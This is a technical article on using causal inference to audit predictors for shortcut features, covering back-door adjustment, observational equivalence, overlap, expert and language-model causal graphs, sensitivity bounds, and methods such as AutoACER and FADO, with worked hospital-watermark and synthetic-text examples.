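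Back-door adjustment compares patients within each district and then averages over the districts, using each district's share of the whole population:

P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) = Σ_u P(Y=1 | A=a, U=u) × P(U=u).

This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 for either value of a, so the estimated effect is 0, which is correct. The plain comparison in the bottom row uses the same four infection rates and differs only in weighting them by P(U=u | A=a), which is 0.9 or 0.1.

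Back-door paths, such as A ← U → Y, get their name because they start with an arrow pointing into the feature, A. In *Reflection on modern methods*, Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022) state that the variables adjusted for must block every non-causal path between the feature and the outcome, and must include nothing that the feature affects.

The drug example, where A → U → Y, shows why the second half of the rule matters. The records are the same as those in the table, except that "high blood level" replaces "badly hit district". If the auditor adjusts for blood level, the formula again gives 0, which was correct for the watermark, but the drug's true effect is 0.48.

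Adjusting for everything in the dataset by default is therefore unsafe. Many researchers nevertheless believe that more adjustment is always better, according to *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* (Poppe, Steen and colleagues, 2024).

An auditor does not always need the complete graph. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, show that knowing the order of the variables, with causes before effects, is enough. Adjusting for every variable that precedes the feature gives the feature's correct effect, provided that no relevant variable is missing from the data. The auditor therefore adjusts for the district, which precedes the watermark, but not for the blood level, which follows the drug.

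In *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) require, instead of the graph, data that contain all direct causes of the outcome and nothing that the outcome affects. The share of cases with Y=1 at each combination of inputs then gives the direct effect of every input, regardless of which inputs cause which others. A predictor that reproduces those shares exactly also reproduces the true direct effects, so any gap between its direct effects and the true ones is an error in the fit.

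Under this requirement, hidden variables are a problem only if they directly cause the outcome. In the watermark example, the district is such a cause, and hospitals may well not have recorded it.

### Two explanations for the same records

If the records don't include the district, only the bottom row of the table remains. Of every 1,000 patients, 370 have both the watermark and the infection, 130 have only the watermark, 130 have only the infection, and 370 have neither.

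The true explanation is that the district causes both the watermark and the infection, and the watermark does nothing. Another possible explanation is that there is no hidden cause, half the scans receive a watermark at random, and the watermark raises the probability of infection from 0.26 to 0.74. The watermark's true effect is 0 under the first explanation and 0.48 under the second. Both explanations predict the same four frequencies, so any dataset, whatever its size, is equally probable under both.

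This is called observational equivalence. (Nobody would believe the second explanation of a watermark, but only because everybody knows how watermarks work. With an unfamiliar protein in place of the watermark, it would be a serious possibility.)

Squires and Uhler (2022), in *Causal Structure Learning*, describe how far data can narrow the choice when every variable is on record. Graphs that imply the same pattern of independence between variables form an equivalence class, and without assumptions about the mathematical form of the relationships, observation can identify the class but not the graph within it. In the full table, A and Y are associated overall but independent within each value of U. Three graphs imply this pattern:

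- A ← U → Y, where the true effect of A on Y is 0
- A → U → Y, where it is 0.48
- A ← U ← Y, where it is 0

The data do rule out A → U ← Y, because A and Y would then be unrelated overall. If an experiment sets A at random and U changes as a result, only A → U → Y remains.

### Three graphs for labelled texts and images

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, apply this reasoning to datasets of labelled texts and images. They draw three graphs of how such a dataset might arise, each with an unobserved cause U that can make a harmless feature correlate with the label.

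| What determines the label | Can an auditor compute the feature's true effect? |
|---|---|
| Only the input that the predictor also sees | Yes, given a way to edit the feature in the input |
| Recorded features and an unobserved core of the input | Yes, if the records include every feature that causes the label |
| The same, plus an unobserved cause that also affects the feature | No |

The positive answers are their Proposition 3.1. None of the three graphs covers anti-causal tasks, because the label is always an effect.

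Take first the case where the label depends only on the input, as when annotators read a comment and mark it as rude or not. The auditor can average over all the inputs x that might result from setting the feature to a:

P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_x P(Y | x, do(A=a)) × P(x | do(A=a)).

An annotator who sees x does not know or care how x came to have its features, so P(Y | x, do(A=a)) is simply P(Y | x). This leaves

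P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_x P(Y | x) × P(x | do(A=a)).

The first factor comes from the labelled data and the second from editing inputs. The hidden cause U may affect the feature and the rest of the text to any degree, because it can affect the label only through text that the auditor has.

For example, let A be writing in capital letters. Suppose that 70% of comments in capitals contain an insult, compared with 20% of other comments. Annotators mark insulting comments as rude 95% of the time if they are in capitals and 85% if they are not, and harmless comments 15% and 5% of the time. They therefore mark 71% of all comments in capitals as rude (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.15) and 21% of the others, a difference of 0.50. But converting a comment to capitals does not add or remove an insult, so the share of insults stays the same and the formula gives a true effect of 0.10. A predictor whose output changes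 by 0.50 when a comment is converted to capitals has a gap of 0.40.

Almost every real text occurs only once, so the auditor cannot calculate P(Y | x) directly from the data and has to estimate it with a model. The predictor under audit is itself a model of P(Y | x), but using it in the formula would make the "true effect" equal to the effect on the prediction, and the gap would be zero however bad the shortcut. A second model trained on the same data may have learned the same shortcut. New annotations of the edited texts avoid this circularity.

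Kumar and colleagues want to avoid assuming that users know which graph is right, so their general method adjusts for the input instead of applying the formula. This can fail when the label depends only on the input, because the input is then a mediator between feature and label. Adjusting for all of it would remove the real effect of capital letters along with the spurious part.

Where recorded features cause the label, no editing is necessary. Kumar and colleagues have in mind images that someone has rotated, recolored or otherwise transformed. Write W for all the recorded features other than A. The effect follows from

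P(Y | do(A=a)) = Σ_w P(Y | A=a, W=w) × P(W=w).

If A causes the label, holding the other features fixed blocks every path through U, because U affects the label only through recorded features. If A does not cause the label, W contains all the recorded causes, so A adds no information once W is known, and the formula gives 0. The auditor can therefore apply the formula without knowing which features are causes. However, the proof assumes that the features do not affect each other. If A were the drug and W the blood level, the formula would leave out the drug's effect.

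If an unobserved cause affects both the feature and the label, the auditor has the same problem as in the watermark example, where the patient's district is missing from the data. Editing can show what the scan would look like with a different watermark, but it doesn't solve this problem, because P(Y | x) reflects where the patient lives as well as what the scan shows, and editing the scan doesn't change where the patient lives.

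### Overlap

Even with the district on record, the estimate depends on just 100 of the 1,000 patients, those whose watermark does not match their district. If every patient from the badly hit district had the watermark and nobody else did, the auditor could not compare patients with and without it in either district. Positivity, also known as overlap, rules this out by requiring that every kind of case have some chance of each value of the feature. Rodrigues and colleagues list it among the conditions for causal inference.

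The next table varies how closely the watermark follows the district and leaves the infection rates unchanged. The last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error for the adjusted effect.

| How often A matches U | Change in prediction when A changes | Cases in 1,000 where A and U differ | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.48 | 100 | ±0.08 |
| 99% | 0.59 | 10 | ±0.25 |
| 99.9% | 0.60 | 1 | no estimate, since one district offers no comparison |
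| 100% | 0.60 | 0 | no estimate |

A closer match makes the watermark more useful to a predictor, but it also leaves fewer cases from which to tell that the watermark itself has no effect. The strongest shortcuts are therefore the hardest to confirm from observed data. Kumar and colleagues also warn that effect estimates are error-prone when the spurious correlation is high.

Statistical software will often still produce an estimate by extending a fitted curve to combinations that never occurred in the data, but that estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

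Overlap gets worse as the auditor adjusts for more variables. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the records into 1,024 groups, and each group needs records with and without the feature. Text is an extreme case, because the full text usually shows whether the feature is present, so two records with the same text cannot differ in the feature. An auditor who adjusts for a summary of the text instead has to make another causal judgement about which parts the summary can safely leave out.

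### Interventions that are not well defined

The formulas assume that "set A to a" has a definite meaning. This is true for a watermark, but what it would mean to change race in a text is much less clear.

Kumar and colleagues study a collection of tweets in which a program inferred each author's race from dialect. They asked the language model GPT-3.5 to rewrite each tweet as if its author were of the other race. In one example, a tweet about eating at a restaurant chain gains new spellings, an exclamation mark and a hashtag about craving the restaurant. The author is still the same person. An auditor might want to know the effect of the spelling, of the reader's belief about the author, or of the author having grown up differently and perhaps tweeted about other things. These would not all change the tweet's sentiment by the same amount.

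The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has long argued that an effect is poorly defined when the intervention is vague. His best-known example is obesity. People can lose weight by exercising, eating less or taking up smoking, and these methods have different effects on lifespan. "The effect of losing weight" therefore has no single value until someone specifies the method.

In the tweets, the effect of the rewrite is an average over all the changes the language model made. If a hashtag alone raised the probability of a positive label by 0.20, and the language model added one to a quarter of the tweets, hashtags would contribute 0.05 to the "effect of race". A language model that made different changes would give a different figure. Scans are harder still, because an X-ray has no part that an editor could replace to change only the patient's race. The edit might also alter apparent body size, bone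 density or the traces of a particular scanner, each of which is a separate feature with its own effect.

The usual remedy is to name a narrower feature. Rodrigues and colleagues advise "years of schooling" instead of "education". Poppe and colleagues define physical activity in their example as at least 150 minutes of moderate to vigorous exercise in a given week, with a memory test the following day. An auditor can also show exactly the same edited texts to the predictor and to human annotators. The gap between their responses is then well defined even if "race" is not, but it describes only that set of edits and should be named after them.

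### Randomized experiments

Assigning a feature at random ensures that no other variable affects it, so the auditor can compare average outcomes without knowing what the confounders are. Randomization also guarantees overlap, and the experimenter has to decide what the intervention is. It is the best source of causal knowledge for features that someone can assign, such as a watermark or the wording of a message.

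Many features in medical records cannot be randomized. Nobody can assign patients an age, and Poppe and colleagues note that ethical and practical obstacles rule out many other trials. Even a randomized trial may not randomize the feature of interest. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs, chance decided who received a placebo but not who took it. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, recount that patients who took their placebo survived at a different rate from those who did not, and that this convinced many researchers that no adjustment could be trusted.

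Researchers are confident that they know the true effect of taking a placebo because it contains no active drug, so the trial offers a rare test of adjustment on real data. In *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation*, Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues (2024) drew causal graphs for this question in several ways and used each graph to choose which variables to adjust for. When they used only measurements from the start of the trial, every choice of variables gave a similar, biased estimate. The choice mattered once they also adjusted for measurements taken during the trial, and the graph that began from the known predictors of death then performed best.

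### Graphs drawn by experts

Without an experiment, someone who knows the subject has to supply the causal graph. Experts do not always find this difficult. *Urinary tract infections in children*, which describes the development of a diagnostic tool, reports that clinicians found many of the causal links intuitive and uncontroversial because they concerned clear, often visible events in an obvious order.

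Other groups have struggled to draw causal graphs. *Consensus elements for observational research on COVID-19-related long-term outcomes* reports that none of four expert groups finished its graph in a two-day meeting, and that a smaller group needed four more meetings to produce one. Rodrigues and colleagues brought together 20 patients, clinicians, researchers and health officials for two and a half hours to draw graphs about online medical consultations. For one outcome, hospital use, they compared the participants' graph with one the research team had drawn from the literature. The merged graph had 15 confounders, and each group had missed some of them. Both groups had named seven, the research team alone had named six (including the patient's gender), and the participants alone had named two (the patient's command of English and digital literacy).

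People also differ in how sure they are about causal links. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 participants about the links in a textbook network of eight variables concerning lung disease. Some participants were confident about nearly everything, while others were sure of some answers and unsure of others. How far the group agreed also varied widely by question. Lin and colleagues propose pooling many such judgements so that individual errors cancel out, but pooling will not remove an error that most of the crowd shares.

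Even recording what people believe adds noise. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) cites a study in which two coders turned people's spoken explanations into graphs. When one coder drew a link between two factors, the other drew it 77% of the time.

Articles that publish causal graphs often don't explain where the arrows came from. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 causal graphs from four leading medical journals. For 70% of the graphs, the articles gave no evidence for the arrows, and only 15% reported that experts had been involved. In 54% of cases, the researchers' adjustments did not match their own graph. Some left out confounders in the graph, usually because they lacked the data, and some adjusted for variables that the graph did not call for. Guidance on developing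 such graphs is also limited. Poppe and colleagues found 11 texts on the subject, none of which described how to consult experts.

The strong assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows, and there are many of them. According to *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, a review of 234 health research articles, the typical published graph contained less than half of the possible arrows. Only 37% of the available graphs included any unobserved variable, although a hidden common cause can make an effect of 0 appear to be 0.48.

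Disagreement about the causal graph can change the estimated effect a great deal. *Let's DAG in* describes a project in which 174 research teams analyzed the same two datasets and estimated effects that differed even in direction, largely because they had included different variables. But an auditor needs only a valid set of variables to adjust for, and the same set may be valid under two different graphs. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) compared one graph with 300 random ones and found that the more similar two graphs were, the more of their valid adjustment sets they shared. Two experts who disagree about an arrow between patients' income and occupation may both want to adjust for both variables, in which case the auditor does not have to resolve the disagreement.

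### Algorithms and language models

Causal discovery algorithms infer a graph from data by testing which variables are independent of each other. For the three variables in the worked example, a perfect algorithm would return the three graphs listed earlier, so the feature's effect could still be either 0 or 0.48.

To get even this far, the algorithm has to assume that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Squires and Uhler explain how this can fail. If a feature raises the outcome along one path and lowers it along another, the two influences may nearly cancel, and in a small sample the algorithm will take the feature to be irrelevant. Poppe and colleagues add that the inference relies on the data containing all common causes. For an auditor who suspects a hidden confounder, that assumes away the problem. (Some algorithms do allow for unobserved variables,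 at the price of leaving more arrows undecided.)

Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues (2026) state in *From Guess2Graph* that these algorithms also often do poorly on limited samples. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for still evaluating them on toy datasets with simple metrics. Some researchers have applied such algorithms to a predictor's own outputs, an approach that belongs with audits of observed data.

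A language model, by contrast, needs no data about the variables. The auditor gives it the names of two variables and asks whether one causes the other. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that even a perfect expert's answers to such questions can produce a wrong graph. Smoking damages the lungs, and lung damage leads to respiratory disease. An expert asked only about smoking and respiratory disease would correctly say that smoking causes the disease. If the auditor draws an arrow for every such answer, the graph will contain a direct arrow from smoking to disease that should not be there. The order of the variables will still be right, and if there are no hidden variables, the order is enough to choose which variables to adjust for.

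Real models also made mistakes when asked about pairs of variables. Their answers often formed cycles, in which A causes B, B causes C and C causes A, so no order exists. Vashishtha and colleagues got better results by asking about three variables at a time, forbidding cycles within each group of three, and taking a vote across the groups. With this method, the small models Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B produced more accurate orders than GPT-4 did with questions about pairs. The method also helped human annotators. Current models are far stronger than these, so the error rates are out of date, but the problem with pairs of variables applies to any expert.

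Evaluating newer models requires deciding what counts as a correct answer. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) takes its reference graphs from diagrams in published papers. A second annotator copied 37 of the diagrams and missed only 22 of their 879 arrows, so the benchmark appears to reproduce the diagrams faithfully. The diagrams themselves may still be wrong, and the medical graphs that Deng and Du reviewed give some reason for doubt. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) calls for entirely new tests. New tests matter because the standard test graphs may be in a model's training data, and recalling a famous graph doesn't show that the model can supply an unfamiliar one.

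Audits for shortcuts often need facts that are not widely known. A language model can be expected to output that COVID-19 clouds the lungs, but not that one hospital changed its watermark in March, or which patients the ambulances took there, unless it is given that information. The people who collected the data are a better source for such facts.

Combining the two sources is risky because a wrong answer from an expert or a language model can override correct evidence in the data. According to Hiremath and colleagues, existing methods that impose such answers on an algorithm have guarantees only if the answers are perfect or come with reliable estimates of their uncertainty. Their own method uses the answers to decide which statistical tests to run first, but draws its conclusions from the test results.

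### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When the available knowledge does not determine the true effect, an auditor can still report a range. *Building Causal Graphs for Applied Research* also recommends using causal graphs to help design sensitivity analyses and bounds when the assumptions are doubtful. Poppe and colleagues mention the simplest version, in which the auditor draws several plausible graphs and repeats the calculation for each.

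When the records omit the district, an auditor can start by bounding the effect from the data alone, with no causal assumptions. To find P(Y=1 | do(A=1)), the auditor needs to know whether each patient would be infected if they had the watermark. In every 1,000 patients, 500 have the watermark, and 370 of those have the infection. The records don't show how many of the other 500 would have been infected if they had had the watermark. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the probability lies between 0.37 and 0.87. By the same reasoning, P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) lies between 0.13 and 0.63. The true effect is therefore at least 0.37 − 0.63 = −0.26 and at most 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74.

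For a yes-or-no feature and outcome, this range is always exactly 1 wide, half of what it would be without data. It always includes both zero and the observed difference, here 0.48. Bounds without assumptions can therefore never show that a predictor which has learned exactly that difference is taking a shortcut, but they can expose an overconfident predictor. If changing the watermark moved the prediction from 0.05 to 0.95, the effect on the prediction would be 0.90, which would differ from the true effect by at least 0.16 whatever the hidden causes were.

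Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by asking how strong a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose there is one hidden yes-or-no cause, which raises the probability of the outcome by g whatever the value of A. Let d be the difference in how common this cause is between cases with the feature and cases without it. Then

observed difference = true effect + g × d.

In the worked example, g is 0.6 (infection rates of 80% and 20%) and d is 0.8 (90% and 10% of patients from the badly hit district), so g × d accounts for the whole 0.48. A predictor given only A learns the observed difference, so its gap is exactly g × d.

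An auditor who knows neither number may still be able to limit them. If no plausible hidden cause changes the risk by more than 0.3 or differs in frequency by more than 0.5, the gap is at most 0.15 in either direction, and the predictor's reliance on the feature is mostly justified. Upper limits cannot establish that a feature is a shortcut, because they never exclude a gap of zero. That requires lower limits. Suppose public records show that living in the district raises the risk of infection by at least 0.4, and the hospital confirms that patients with its watermark are at least 50 percentage points more likely to come from that district. The gap is then at least 0.20, and the auditor can work this out without linking any patient's scan to an address.

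## Tests on constructed data where the true effect is known

Constructed data let researchers check a method's estimate of a feature's effect against the true effect, which is usually unknown in real data. A researcher who writes the program that generates the data knows every arrow in the causal graph and how strong it is. The researcher can then calculate the true effect, or find it by running the program with the feature set to each value. To test a method, the researcher gives it the data without the program and compares its estimate with the true effect.

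A method that fails a test on constructed data when its assumptions hold is not worth trying on hospital records. Passing shows that the method can recover effects from data of that kind, but simulated datasets cannot establish whether real records are similar.

### Estimating the effect of words on a label

Kumar and colleagues turned the comparison of the two effects into a training method, causal effect regularization, which they call AutoACER. It first estimates each attribute's (their word for a feature) effect on the label. It then trains a classifier with a penalty for any difference between that estimate and the attribute's effect on the classifier's prediction.

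The first stage can use either of two estimators. The simpler one, Direct, trains a neural network g(X, A) to predict the label from the input X and the attribute A. It then averages the change in the network's output when A switches from 0 to 1:

Direct = E[g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)].

This is back-door adjustment with the whole input in place of the patient's district. The other estimator, Riesz, ends with the same average but also trains the network on a second task, learning a weight for each case. For a yes-or-no attribute, the weight is 1/P(A=1 | X) if the case has the attribute and −1/P(A=0 | X) if it does not. Multiplying each label by its weight and averaging the results would give the adjusted effect. Because the two tasks share the network's inner layers, those layers have to keep whatever information in the input predicts the attribute, including any recorded confounders.

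To test the estimators, Kumar and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial sentences. Each sentence contains three fruits or three flowers, three words of praise or of criticism, and three film genres, either dark ones such as "horror" and "crime" or light ones such as "comedy" and "romance". The label depends on the first two choices:

| | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 1% have Y=1 | 70% have Y=1 |
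| Flowers | 30% have Y=1 | 99% have Y=1 |

Changing fruits to flowers therefore raises the probability of Y by 0.29, and changing criticism to praise raises it by 0.69. Genre has no effect, but it matches the tone in a share κ of the sentences, with light genres accompanying praise and dark genres accompanying criticism. At κ = 0.5 genre and tone are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always match. Tone is thus a confounder of genre and label. A second version of the data omits the tone words, which hides the confounder.

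The next table gives the estimated effect of genre. The true effect is always 0. The second column is the unadjusted difference in how often Y occurs between sentences with light and dark genres, which follows from the percentages above.

| κ | Plain difference | Direct, tone observed | Riesz, tone observed | Direct, tone hidden | Riesz, tone hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
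| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

When the sentences include the tone words, both estimators remove most of the spurious difference, and Riesz does better at high correlations. Both get worse as κ rises because of poor overlap. At κ = 0.99, only about ten of the 1,000 sentences break the pattern.

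When tone is hidden, the estimators have nothing left to adjust for, so their estimates follow the plain difference, which is an association rather than an effect. An audit using these estimates would miss the shortcut. A classifier trained on the same sentences will also learn to change its prediction by about 0.68 when the genre changes. The auditor would subtract an estimate of about 0.7 from that and find almost no gap, although the real gap is 0.68 because the true effect is zero.

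The software package ShortcutDetector implements the first stage of the method by Kumar and colleagues with the Direct estimator. It flags an attribute as a shortcut if its estimated effect is below a threshold (0.1 in the documentation's example). By that rule, genre would count as a shortcut up to κ = 0.8 with tone observed, but only at κ = 0.5 with tone hidden. The rule therefore fails to flag genre at higher values of κ, where a classifier gains most by relying on it.

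A threshold on the average effect can also flag a real cause as a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues built a second dataset from handwritten 3s and 4s on red or green backgrounds. The label depends on digit and color together, so the same color change turns the label from 0 to 1 for one digit and from 1 to 0 for the other. These changes cancel, as with "was" and "wasn't" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, and the average effect of color is about zero. The published estimates for this dataset are for the image's rotation, which is spurious. If the threshold were applied to color, it would flag color as a shortcut even with a perfect estimate of the effect, although no classifier can do this task without color.

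### Training a classifier to match the estimate

In the second stage, the classifier f minimizes

classification error + R × Σᵢ E[(f(x) − f(x′) − TEᵢ)²],

where x′ is the input x with attribute i switched, TEᵢ is the estimated effect of that attribute on the label, and R sets the strength of the penalty. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* pursues the same aim through the training data, by generating altered texts and adjusting their labels to fit the estimated effect.

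Kumar and colleagues measure the result with ΔProb (Delta Prob), the change in the classifier's predicted probability when someone switches the spurious attribute in the input. ΔProb is the attribute's effect on the prediction. If the attribute's true effect is 0, ΔProb also equals the gap between the effect on the prediction and the true effect. They also report average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases that fit the spurious correlation and cases that break it.

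On the sentences with hidden tone, their classifier had higher group accuracy than ordinary training and four other methods at every κ, and its ΔProb was near zero. On the digits, its accuracy was about the same as most of the others', but its ΔProb was much lower. On the tweets labelled by the author's inferred race, a competing method had the best group accuracy but relied on race more than an ordinary classifier did. Good accuracy on the cases that break a correlation is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores the attribute.

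The result for hidden tone is puzzling because the penalty pushed the classifier towards an effect of up to 0.7 when the correct target was 0. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the ranking of the estimates matters more than their accuracy, and they prove a version of this claim for a simpler penalty. That penalty divides the size of the classifier's weight on each attribute by the attribute's estimated effect.

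Suppose a real cause has an estimated effect of 0.30, and a shortcut has an estimated effect of 0.20 but a true effect of 0. The penalty per unit of weight is 3.33 on the cause and 5 on the shortcut. The theorem applies to weights whose squares add up to 1. Putting all the weight on the cause gives a penalty of 3.33. Weights of 0.8 on the cause and 0.6 on the shortcut give 0.8 × 3.33 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.7, and every other mixture also gives more than 3.33. With a suitable penalty strength, training will therefore produce the classifier that ignores the shortcut, even though the shortcut's estimated effect is wrong by 0.20.

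The theorem relies on narrow assumptions. The classifier must be linear and use a fixed representation of the input that stores each attribute in a separate set of numbers, which real text encoders rarely do. With several causes and shortcuts, the estimates for the causes must also exceed those for the shortcuts by a certain factor. The theorem then guarantees only that the best shortcut-free classifier scores better on the penalized objective than the classifier that ordinary training would produce.

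The theorem also cannot explain the result for hidden tone, because the estimated effects are in the wrong order. The estimated effect of fruits and flowers, the real cause, stays close to its true value of 0.29 at every κ. The estimate for genre, the shortcut, overtakes it at a κ of 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the estimator. At κ = 0.99, the Direct estimates are 0.31 for the real cause and 0.67 for the shortcut. The theorem's penalty per unit of weight would then be 3.2 on the real cause and 1.5 on the shortcut, which would favor the shortcut.

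In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues deliberately set the target for genre to 1, the largest possible error, and ΔProb still stayed near zero. They describe this as a form of self-correction. The formula for the penalty suggests a duller explanation, since as printed it takes no account of the direction of the switch. Let d be the change in the prediction when genre goes from 0 to 1. For a sentence that starts at 1 the penalty is (d − TE)², and for a sentence that starts at 0 it is (−d − TE)². Half the sentences are of each kind, so the average is

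½(d − TE)² + ½(d + TE)² = d² + TE².

This is smallest at d = 0 whatever the value of TE. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the penalty discouraged any reliance on genre, and the first-stage estimate did not affect which classifier the penalty favored. The same penalty would suppress a real cause just as strongly. The experiments would not have revealed this, because they concentrated on attributes that the researchers believed to be spurious.

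Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, find a stricter requirement for the estimates. They analyze a linear model with a penalty that multiplies each squared weight by 1 divided by the estimated effect. When the shortcut is an exact mixture of the real causes, a correct ranking is generally not enough, and the shortcut's weight disappears only as its estimated effect approaches zero. Part of the disagreement comes from the squaring, because the squared penalty on a tiny weight is close to zero and some reliance on the shortcut tends to remain. Hong and colleagues also show that the penalty shrinks the weights of real causes as well as shortcuts, and warn that inaccurate estimates can push a model towards a shortcut.

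### A network trained on simulated causal systems

AutoACER estimates effects from scratch for each dataset. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) instead trained one network on about 1.2 million simulated datasets and applied it unchanged to new ones. Such a network is called a prior-fitted network because the simulator that produces its training data serves as a prior, a statement of which causal systems are likely before anyone looks at the data.

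Each training example starts with a randomly drawn causal system of 3 to 15 features and an outcome. The program generates 512 cases from this system without intervening on any feature. It also calculates how setting each feature would affect the outcome, using a formula for linear systems and 4,096 simulated interventions for most of the others. The network receives only the 512 cases and outputs the effects of all the features at once. Training reduces the squared error of these outputs.

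The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It alternates between comparing entries within each row, which relates the features of one case, and comparing entries within each column, which relates the cases. A marker identifies the outcome column. When Flaxman and colleagues retrained the network without that marker, it learned nothing.

For each feature the network estimates

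τ = (E[Y | do(A=+1)] − E[Y | do(A=−1)]) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and A is on a scale on which +1 and −1 are one standard deviation above and below the average. Apart from the units, this is the effect on the outcome. FADO does not examine any predictor, so an auditor would have to measure the effect on the prediction separately and put it on the same scale.

Flaxman and colleagues tested FADO on new systems from each of the simulator's 11 families. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true effects for five of these families, with 200 systems each and five features per system. In the last column, the estimate is the plain correlation between feature and outcome.

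| Family of systems | FADO | Plain correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Polynomial | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Random neural networks | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Linear with a hidden confounder | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Random neural networks with a hidden confounder | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The method reaches these high figures without a causal graph because the simulated systems have features that real data may lack. Squires and Uhler's limit on what observation can reveal applies when nothing is known about the mathematical form of the relationships, but here the form is known. Suppose X is spread evenly over a range and Y is X plus evenly spread noise. The scatter of Y around its average is then the same at every value of X, but the scatter of X varies with Y, because an extreme Y is possible only if X is extreme too. This asymmetry shows that X causes Y and not the reverse. If X and the noise are both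 bell-shaped (Gaussian), the asymmetry vanishes and both directions fit equally well.

On linear systems with non-Gaussian noise, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects. LiNGAM, an older algorithm designed specifically for such systems, reached 1.00. With Gaussian noise, the correlation fell to 0.79 for FADO and 0.39 for LiNGAM.

A correlation is also unaffected by scale. If a method returned exactly half of every true effect, its correlation with the true effects would be 1, but every gap calculated from it would be wrong. Results on five small test structures show that FADO gets the scale wrong in at least some cases. Flaxman and colleagues compared its scores on these structures with those from SHAP, a popular measure of how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions.

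| Structure | Feature | True effect | FADO | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause: X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.33 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Recorded confounder: X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Mediator: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Mediator: X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Effect of the outcome: Y → X₁ | X₁ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Common effect: X₁ → C ← Y | C | 0 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

FADO separates causes from non-causes in all five structures, but it underestimates the direct cause's effect by half. A flawless predictor would therefore appear to have a gap of about 0.67 for that cause. Flaxman and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank features, not to estimate effect size.

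They also hope that disagreements between FADO and SHAP will help users find non-causal associations in a model. The two methods disagree clearly on three features, but none of these is necessarily a shortcut. X₁ in the mediator structure is like the drug in the earlier example, which a good predictor ignores if it also receives the blood level. A feature that the outcome causes may be a stable sign of disease, like lung opacity, or an unstable one. A common effect, which depends partly on the outcome and partly on something else, may also be stable or unstable.

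When a feature and the outcome share a recorded cause Z, as in the second row, FADO and SHAP both score the feature as unimportant, because the predictor can use Z directly. The watermark becomes a shortcut when the patient's district is missing from the data. The district is then a hidden confounder, and hidden confounders are one of FADO's weaknesses.

### When the data do not settle the effect

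Flaxman and colleagues prove that the best possible output for a network trained this way is the average of the true effects in all the causal systems that could have produced the table, weighted by how probable each system is under the simulator and the data. If all the systems that fit the data imply the same effect, the average approaches that effect as the data grow. Otherwise, the output will depend on the simulator no matter how much data there is.

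Their own example has one feature X and an outcome Y, with Gaussian noise and a correlation of 0.6. The effect is 1.2 if X causes Y, since FADO's scale covers two standard deviations, and 0 if Y causes X. Both systems generate identical data, so a network trained on a simulator that produces them equally often will output 0.6, which is wrong in either case. If the simulator produced X → Y three times as often as Y → X, the network would output 0.9 for the same data.

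Still, 0.6 is a defensible answer for a method that uses only these data. Its squared error is 0.36 whichever system is real, and no such method can guarantee a smaller error. Reporting the plain association, 1.2, gives a squared error of 0 if X causes Y and 1.44 if it does not. But 0.6 does not help an auditor decide whether a predictor's reliance on X is justified, because it is halfway between the two possible effects, 0 and 1.2.

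FADO's error bars do not reliably show this. Flaxman and colleagues compute them by resampling the rows of the table and running the network again, which measures the noise from having few cases. More cases do not reduce uncertainty about the direction of an arrow. In the example, a very large table would give 0.6 on every resample, so the interval would narrow around 0.6 and exclude both possible true values. In tests on linear systems whose effects the data do not determine, intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so 39% of the time, and only 25% of the time for real causes. The width of the intervals is still somewhat useful for ranking, because wider intervals tended to have larger errors.

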